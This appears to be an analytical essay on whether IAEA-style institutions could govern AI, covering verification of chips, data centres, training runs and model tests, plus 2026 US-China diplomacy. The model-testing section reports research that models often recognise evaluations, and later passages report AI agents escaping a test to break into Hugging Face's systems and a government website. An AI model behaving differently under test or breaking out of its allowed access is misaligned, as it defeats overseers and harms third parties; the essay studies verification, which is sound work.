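All these proposals draw analogies with existing organisations, which some critics think is a mistake. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz finds these objections throughout the literature on an "IAEA for AI". *International AI Institutions* adds that governments are less willing to create new organisations than they were when the model organisations were founded, and now often extend existing bodies or sign non-binding agreements instead.

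The Carnegie Endowment concludes that no single institution is worth copying. It expects a "regime complex", in which several institutions with overlapping tasks govern AI and none is in charge of the others. Microsoft's case studies similarly favour deciding which functions AI needs before choosing a model for each. For example, one body might assess the scientific evidence, another keep a registry of chips, and a third write testing standards. But overlapping bodies can leave gaps, and a government can choose the most lenient one.

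Hatz defends the use of analogy on the basis of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that they use the comparison in three ways that do not require the technologies to be very similar. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one. They draw warnings from events such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. They also use the comparison to make radical ideas respectable, because governments once took equally radical plans seriously. On this view, it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

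Hatz argues persuasively that analogies can warn designers of problems. A designer who knows why American drug makers opposed biological inspections will think about trade secrets before proposing visits to data centres. Her evidence is weaker on whether analogies lead to good designs overall. She included only works that used a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded a writer who briefly dismissed the comparison. The 43 works show how people use the analogy, but none of their proposals has been tested in practice.

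Her defence also leaves much of the critics' argument unanswered, because she does not claim that an organisation that worked for uranium would work for AI. Choosing by function still requires analogy. Someone who decides that AI needs inspections has to estimate whether governments would admit the inspectors and whether the inspectors would find anything, and the only evidence on how international inspection works in practice comes from other technologies. The comparison is most useful when it is specific, because "an IAEA for AI" could mean a right to enter data centres, a seat reserved for the most advanced countries or a ban on exports to violators, and each has a different record.

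## Could inspectors detect what matters in AI?

Both kinds of proposal assume that somebody can check whether AI developers follow the rules. Officials could examine the chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs, the finished model's weights (the parameters that training produced), the model's behaviour, and the company's safety procedures. Chips and data centres are the easiest to check, but governments care about them mainly because of what the models might do.

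The methods are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting the use of AI chips. Six are meant to prove a developer's claims, and only one of those, physical inspection, is ready to use. Most of the other methods that are ready, such as reading a cloud company's billing records, need the company's cooperation.

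Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even then. The five years start only when governments begin that effort, and Harack estimates in *AI Verification* (2026) that a complete system is still a few years away.

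| What officials would check | Evidence | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, counts on site, signal delays | Counting is ready; remote location checks are close |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Ready for large sites |
| Training runs | Power, network and chip records; repeating parts of the run | Rough estimates are ready; proof needs research |
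| Model weights | A digital fingerprint of one exact version | Possible for a declared copy; cannot rule out other copies |
| Model behaviour | Tests | In use, but the results are uncertain |
| Safety procedures | Documents, logs, interviews, whistleblowers | Ready, but practice may differ from paper |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory these processors use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre.

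Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably have traceable owners too, but perhaps a million do not, enough to fill ten data centres with 100,000 chips each. Epoch has matched only about 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources.

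Once inspectors know where the chips should be, they can visit and count them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls such visits established but invasive. A newer, less invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would show roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what.

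Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

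The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate that is probably too low. The IAEA already covers about as many sites, so an inspectorate of similar size could visit every large data centre. But there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and inspectors would struggle to cover them all, as the OPCW does with chemical plants. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each involves billions of dollars, but much harder to track the top hundred, let alone the top thousand.

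A search could miss even a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

### What could inspectors learn about a training run?

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume the company gets 40% of that speed:

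100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations then takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. The chips draw 100 megawatts at 1 kilowatt each, and cooling brings the total well above that. Over 145 days, the chips alone use about 350 gigawatt-hours, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes for a year.

A site like this would be hard to overlook, and the largest are much bigger. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 MW. A site of that size could finish the run in two to three weeks.

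But a power meter shows only that the chips are busy, not whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. It also can't give an exact count of operations, because the 40% is an estimate. If inspectors know only that the true figure is between 30% and 50%, they can conclude only that the run used between 3.75 × 10²⁶ and 6.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and can't tell whether it broke a treaty limit of 5 × 10²⁶. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty measuring plutonium in bulk.

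Software can help tell training from other work by examining power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for classifiers that do this, but the results come from operators who had nothing to hide. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who want to conceal training.

A stronger method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model saw in between. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random, redo the computation from the saved weights and check that it produces the next saved version. Suppose the developer had falsified 5% of the hourly records for the 145-day run, which contains 3,480 hours. Inspectors who repeated 60 of those hours would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false record, using less than 2% of the original computing power. This assumes that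 they can recognise a false record when they redo the computation. Large computations rarely repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences.

The inspectors would need the weights and the training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments help to build and guard. During training, the developer would hand over only a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that identifies them without revealing them. Later the developer would bring the data to the neutral site, where computers would check them against the string, run the tests and release only the result. The cryptography is mature, but governments would still have to build the site and trust its hardware.

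Inspectors would also need trustworthy records from the original data centre. One option is to build meters into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them, or about five to eight years in all. Another option is to attach separate devices to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think developers might design and install these after only several months of focused work, though nobody yet knows what this would cost on a large scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes simplifying the task by recording traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, instead of at every chip.

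Ansari proposes holding these devices to the standard that the IAEA applies to its seals, under which tampering has to leave evidence. The devices do not have to be impossible to break. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one for such parallels.

### Six layers of evidence

Inspectors would not have to rely on one method. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

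- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared computation.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres did no undeclared work.
- No large group of chips exists that inspectors don't know about.

A violator would choose the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three claims but only 20% of violations of the fourth, the violator's chance of being caught is about 20%. The fourth claim in the list is probably the hardest to check, because no device on a declared chip can reveal an undeclared one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise notes that checks on chip use work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

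Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle test all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and each failed for unrelated reasons, the six together would have an 88% chance. In practice their failures would be related. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

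The human layers could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers could provide more precise evidence, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, which is encouraging but still far from a working system. Their paper is an early draft without formal peer review, and it covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

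### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

A limit on training compute limits danger only indirectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use a limit on training compute instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for that.

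Computation becomes a weaker stand-in for capability as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations today will need one twenty-seventh as many in three years, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. The data centre in the example could then do the work in five days, or a company could take the full 145 days and use only 3,700 chips, which draw less than 4 MW. After just over two years, the 145-day run would already fit into a 10,000-chip site, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

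Nobody knows the true rate well. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, but its range ran from five months to fourteen. Over three years the difference becomes very large:

| Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Chips for a 145-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
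| 14 months | 1.8 times | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4,400 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 700 |

Satellites could still find the site at the slow rate, but at the fast rate the chips would fit into part of an ordinary office building. Better chips would further reduce the number needed.

Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in training cost every two years, equivalent to 3.2 times a year, but that figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices for using a finished model have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the task, according to figures in Gomes (2026), *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Those prices show how quickly existing capabilities spread, but not how much computing power it takes to train a model.

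*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a model reaches a known test score with fewer operations than before. This is sensible, but developers could exceed a lower limit at sites that inspectors are less able to find.

How much that matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans on training runs with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With the chips in the example, a 145-day training run needs 200,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ operations, 20,000 to reach 10²⁶ and 200 to reach 10²⁴. Belfield's threshold of about 10²⁶ therefore covers sites that foreign governments can see from space. Trager and colleagues suggest a licensing threshold of about 10²⁴, which extends to clusters that only a national regulator, with access to sales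 records and power bills, has much chance of finding.

The most capable models may continue to need very large data centres, because companies use efficiency gains to build better models as well as cheaper ones. Inspectors could then keep monitoring frontier models for years. They would have much more trouble preventing others from acquiring today's frontier capabilities.

### Is software too intangible to inspect?

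Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces. But AI, they argue, is general-purpose software that people everywhere use and that developers increasingly publish. They conclude that AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain, and that IAEA-style safeguards would not work.

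The objection is still common. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, who calls verification of a comprehensive ban "technically almost impossible". He points to secret research, the large number of users, and how easily developers can build AI into other systems.

The usual reply is that software needs hardware. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which are physical objects from a handful of factories. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is "only one TSMC and one ASML" but nine nuclear powers. Afina and Lewis also accept that training can require supercomputers with enormous processing power. Their conclusion is therefore too strong when applied to training frontier models.

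The reply is much less convincing once training is over. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The equation that nuclear accountants use has no equivalent for model weights, because a developer who gives away a copy still has the original. Inspectors could confirm that a company holds one model and has published another, but they could not rule out that someone else has a copy of the first.

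Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some on home computers. Users can also change the models they download. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. A chip registry would not reveal a computation that small. Gomes still favours regulating hardware, with security features in the chips, but admits that older chips without those features would remain in use.

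Even a model that stays inside one company can become more capable after the main training run. Ansari reports that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. In the example, 1% is a day and a half of work. A company can also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which requires no further training. A rule that covers only the main run therefore misses much of what determines how dangerous a model is.

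The ballast tanks required on oil tankers leave crews no reason to dump oily ballast water at sea. AI chips have no comparable safeguard. Inspectors can count them, but a chip in a licensed data centre can train a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. Built-in controls that blocked computations above a limit would change this, but Ansari describes them as being at the research stage.

### Testing what a model does

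Testing a model directly avoids the guesswork of thresholds, but inspectors must first establish that they have the right model. A fingerprint computed from the weights changes if any parameter does, so inspectors could use it to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it later sold. They would still need some assurance that the company's computers were running that model.

Part of the technology is already in use. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields a computation even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this technology is good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by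 the United States or China.

Inspectors can know which model they have without knowing how it will behave. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. Ten thousand tests have a 63% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. If the public uses the model 100 million times a day, the dangerous behaviour will occur about 10,000 times daily. A rarer fault could go undetected in a very large test programme and still cause harm every day.

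This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and the testers know what to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can measure risk from decades of flights and known types of failure. Tests for a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, give no information about dangers nobody has thought of.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at this. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more such tests won't show inspectors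 how it behaves in ordinary use.

Testers can make their tests more realistic and keep them secret. Harack points out that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer, and that a good test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain dangerous information. But an accused government will find it hard to accept a verdict based on a test it isn't allowed to see. Chemical inspectors can at least send half of a disputed sample to another laboratory for a second analysis.

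### What would a standard-setting body have to check?

An international body could avoid some of these difficulties by setting standards for procedures. Its rules might require a company to test each model for certain dangers before release, let outsiders repeat the tests, report serious incidents and give a named person the power to stop a launch. An auditor could check much of this from documents, logs and interviews. In an audit of a state, the auditor would check the national regulator instead of the company.

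Procedures are much easier to audit than behaviour because whether a company ran a required test before the release date is a yes-or-no question, and an auditor can answer it without the model's weights. Such checks also have some support at the United Nations. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board counts proof of proper safety testing as part of AI verification, alongside evidence about a model's training and capabilities.

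Brundage doubts that outsiders could easily tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. He adds that a dangerous change in AI might conceivably take hours or even minutes, although nobody knows yet. The IAEA's one-month detection goal would be far too slow for that, and so would an audit every few years. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level aims to detect active deception through surprise visits and continuous monitoring. The scheme's designers say that its highest levels are not yet feasible.

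Whistleblowers could reveal some of the violations that inspectors miss, since several people usually have to know when an important safeguard is switched off. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, but these programmes would work less well where the state itself wanted to keep the violation secret.

A more basic problem is choosing the right procedures. ICAO's auditors check whether a country licenses its pilots properly, and they know from long experience that poor licensing leads to crashes. AI has no comparable record, and Baker and colleagues treat writing rules that make AI safer as a separate, unsolved problem. An AI standard would therefore need frequent revision as evidence came in from tests and incidents. Until that evidence built up, a good audit result would show that a company had followed the agreed steps, but it would be much weaker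 evidence that its models were safe.

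## Do governments and AI companies have reason to accept either model?

Better tests would help only if governments required them and companies submitted to them. Few parties would have to agree at the start, because only about a dozen companies train models at or near the frontier. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi in China. A treaty on frontier training could therefore begin with two governments, fewer than the five that had nuclear weapons in 1968.

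Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan also matter because of their role in the chip supply chain. China keeps Taiwan out of UN organisations, which makes including it difficult but not impossible. The IAEA has applied safeguards in Taiwan for decades although Taiwan is not a member.

### Many followers

The count grows once developers publish their models' weights. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. It's hard to translate such a gap into months, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

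If open-weight models still lag private ones by about three months, a treaty covering only the American companies that keep their weights private could delay public access to a dangerous capability by about that long. After that, anyone could download a model that had it. A lag of a year would give governments more time to prepare, but the capability would still spread. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a treaty without China would leave out their main source.

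Customers can also have good reasons to prefer an AI model with fewer restrictions. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, co-founder Clément Delangue later told the UN Security Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model, which had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A strict standard that only some countries adopt could drive such customers to models from other countries.

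### What would companies gain from one set of tests?

AI companies already face several sets of rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while a New York law taking effect on 1 January 2027 allows 72 hours. China has its own rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

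If ten companies each release four models a year and five governments test every model separately, the governments would run 200 evaluations a year, compared with 40 if they accepted each other's results. At $2 million per evaluation, accepting each other's results would save each company $32 million a year, which is little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

Delays could matter much more. If five governments each took a month to test a model, one after another, its release would wait five months instead of one. If the model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, the four extra months would cost the company $2 billion. Airlines would face similar delays if every country had to certify every aircraft from scratch. But the EU, California and New York do not require official approval before a company releases a frontier model. For now, a common test would mostly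 save paperwork, so AI companies have less to gain from it than airlines had from common certificates. They would have more to gain if governments began to require approval.

Companies may also want common rules because the rules would bind their competitors. A company that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "slow down as much as necessary", but said that managing the risks was a task for the whole industry and the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI denied that his company was locked in a race. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

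According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that the race is "the product of choices" by the companies. He is right that each company could stop. But a single company that stops loses sales without ending the race, so a company's request for binding rules can be both sincere and good for business. Large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so regulators have reason to be careful about letting them write the tests.

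The best evidence of what companies will accept comes from Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Most of the leading American companies were willing to follow a common procedure for a market that would regulate them anyway. Meta could stay in that market because developers can show compliance in other ways.

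### Could access to markets or chips reward compliance?

In aviation, countries can refuse an airline whose home regulator is too weak. The EU has a comparable power over AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

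The European Commission's power to test AI models comes closer to inspection than anything ICAO does, since officials can examine both the product and the regulator. They don't need a treaty with the United States to test an American model, as long as the company wants to sell it in Europe. But the Commission has no right to enter a data centre in Texas, and a company could withhold its most dangerous model from Europe and still use it at home.

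Other governments have not yet followed the EU's lead. Huang argues on Völkerrechtsblog that Europe's data protection law changed practice worldwide because companies had to follow it to reach European customers, whereas the AI Act has not had the influence abroad that was hoped for. The comparison may be premature, because many of the AI Act's duties have only just taken effect or have yet to do so. The EU must also consider the risk of retaliation. It gave up its carbon charge on foreign airlines within a year, and the United States objects to global AI rules at least as strongly as it objected to that charge.

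Control over access to chips gives a government more leverage, and the United States already uses it. On 16 November 2026 it announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries, and companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

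The rule shows that a government can attach conditions to chips far from its own borders, but those conditions concern who uses the chips, not how safely they develop AI. A country that fails an American aviation assessment can train inspectors and regain its rating, as Mexico did, but a Chinese company cannot escape this rule by meeting a safety standard. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington could grant licences as a reward for safe development, as Belfield's chip agreement would, but it would have to let China qualify if it wanted China to comply.

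### How perceived danger changes the bargain

Companies benefit from common rules even if nobody fears AI. Governments would need a stronger reason to admit inspectors, and the terms they could accept depend heavily on how much they fear AI.

The earlier example of two rivals who agree not to build a weapon can show this. When a year of cheating alone was worth 12 to a rival, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, the deal held only if inspectors had at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat each year. Now suppose that cheating also carries a yearly risk of a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, that would lower the cheat's payoff by 100. If a rival estimates that risk at r, cheating is worth only 12 − 100r to it, and the deal holds only if the detection rate is at least (9 − 100r) / 18.

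| Yearly risk of disaster, as the government sees it | Value of a year of cheating | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50% |
| 1% | 11 | 44% |
| 5% | 7 | 22% |
| 9% or more | 3 or less | None |

A government that is frightened enough will hold back without any inspectors, but both governments need a reason to keep the deal. In an example with invented numbers, if one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 1%, inspectors need to catch 44% of violations, because the less worried government is more tempted to cheat. The example leaves out the danger when both sides race, which would make a breakdown of the deal worse for everyone but would also make the threat to resume racing less credible.

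The governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, talk about the danger of AI differently. President Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in November 2026 that AI was almost entirely positive, though some aspects needed great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. President Xi Jinping called for joint work against security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Public speeches are weak evidence of what officials believe, and both leaders want the economic benefits. China's government may find it easier to call for restraint because it is behind in AI.

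The prospect of military advantage also tempts governments. A model that finds flaws in software can help defend a hospital's network or attack an enemy's, and the same data centre can serve both a bank and an army. Inspections would therefore risk exposing military secrets, as inspections of satellites would have.

The two powers also hold different positions in the AI race. "We're leading now over China by a lot," Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, and he said he meant to keep it that way. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Washington could therefore see a limit on training as giving up its lead, while Beijing could see it as making that lead permanent, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

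Accidents could give governments more reason to accept inspection, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did. Some have already happened. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June and reached non-public files. By December these incidents had led the two powers to plan a way of warning each other, but had not led either to propose an inspectorate.

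### What did governments and companies ask for?

Amodei and Altman spoke at the Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026. Amodei wanted governments to agree that nobody may use AI to make biological weapons, to test models by the same standards, to get better at evaluating and verifying AI systems, and to tell each other about serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Some news aggregators said he also asked for surprise inspections, but the accounts in Hürriyet Daily News and ABC News do not mention this. Altman called for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them.

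Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that companies could not prevent a disaster on their own. He wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the idea. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. He had taken the same position a year earlier, when, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he told the Council that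 the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump repeated the position at APEC two months after the meeting.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also insisted that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against cliques that force others to take sides.

The table compares these positions with the four steps of writing rules, helping states apply them, auditing states and inspecting facilities.

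| | Position in late 2026 | Highest step it clearly supported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Share good practice; no global regulator | Helping states, on a voluntary basis |
| China | Cooperation, emergency response and help for developing countries | Helping states |
| Britain | One set of global safety standards | Writing rules |
| France | An international framework to regulate AI | Writing rules |
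| OpenAI | International standards and incident reports | Writing rules |
| Anthropic | Common tests, verification and incident reports | Writing rules, with some form of checking |

The American and Chinese governments support sharing advice, but that does not mean they accept a common rule. Amodei's request for verification goes furthest, but he could mean tests of models, checks on data centres or both. A company can also ask for more than it expects to get. His request shows that a leading developer is willing to defend outside checks in public. The chemical industry did the same, but by then chemical companies had already let trial inspectors into their plants.

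### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The day after the Council meeting, Xi arrived at the White House for talks with Trump. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Washington calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not clearly adopt it.

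The Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. But each government would need to require its own companies to report such incidents before the two could agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel. California's law already requires reports, but companies send them to a state agency, not the federal government.

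Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging test methods could help to prepare a common standard, since regulators who use the same test can compare results, but it does not oblige anyone to run the test.

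Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence) and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's version is considerably broader than what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, which was that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

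Neither leader described a way to check this promise, and doing so would be very hard. An inspector who counted every chip in a military data centre would still not know whether an officer had approved an attack or how long the officer had thought about it. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, because commanders do not want weapons that act without permission. The governments will be more tempted to break it where a human decision takes too long, such as in defending against a large drone attack.

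The incident channel still lacked detailed rules when Trump and Xi met, according to Veja. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Events since then mostly support his view, although the promise on military decisions, if both sides confirm it, goes beyond what they announced in Washington.

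### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an intergovernmental AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

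Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). That brought the total to 37. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members (Xinhua, 2026), so another government must have joined separately. China's legislature had approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the ministry said China was the first country to do so.

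According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the agreement creates only a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also work for a secretariat, so this structure alone would not rule out inspections. The functions that governments gave the organisation are better evidence against an inspection role. They include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to a summary by RCC, which brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states.

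"Harmonising" could mean that the organisation writes standards or only encourages members to use similar ones. Xinhua described it in July as a platform for cooperation that would place no unnecessary limits on members' AI development. Its priorities are training, joint research and access to AI for developing countries. Nothing in these descriptions gives it authority to audit a government or enter a data centre. Eight days after the signing, Huang published a proposal for a WAICO with binding standards and compliance monitoring, which would be much stronger than the organisation governments founded.

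The early IAEA also offered poorer countries technical help, but they had to accept checks on how they used it. WAICO offers help without checks, so it is easier to join but has little leverage over a member that develops AI carelessly. China could later attach conditions to the models, chips and training it provides, but WAICO might then lose members that joined because it promised not to restrict them.

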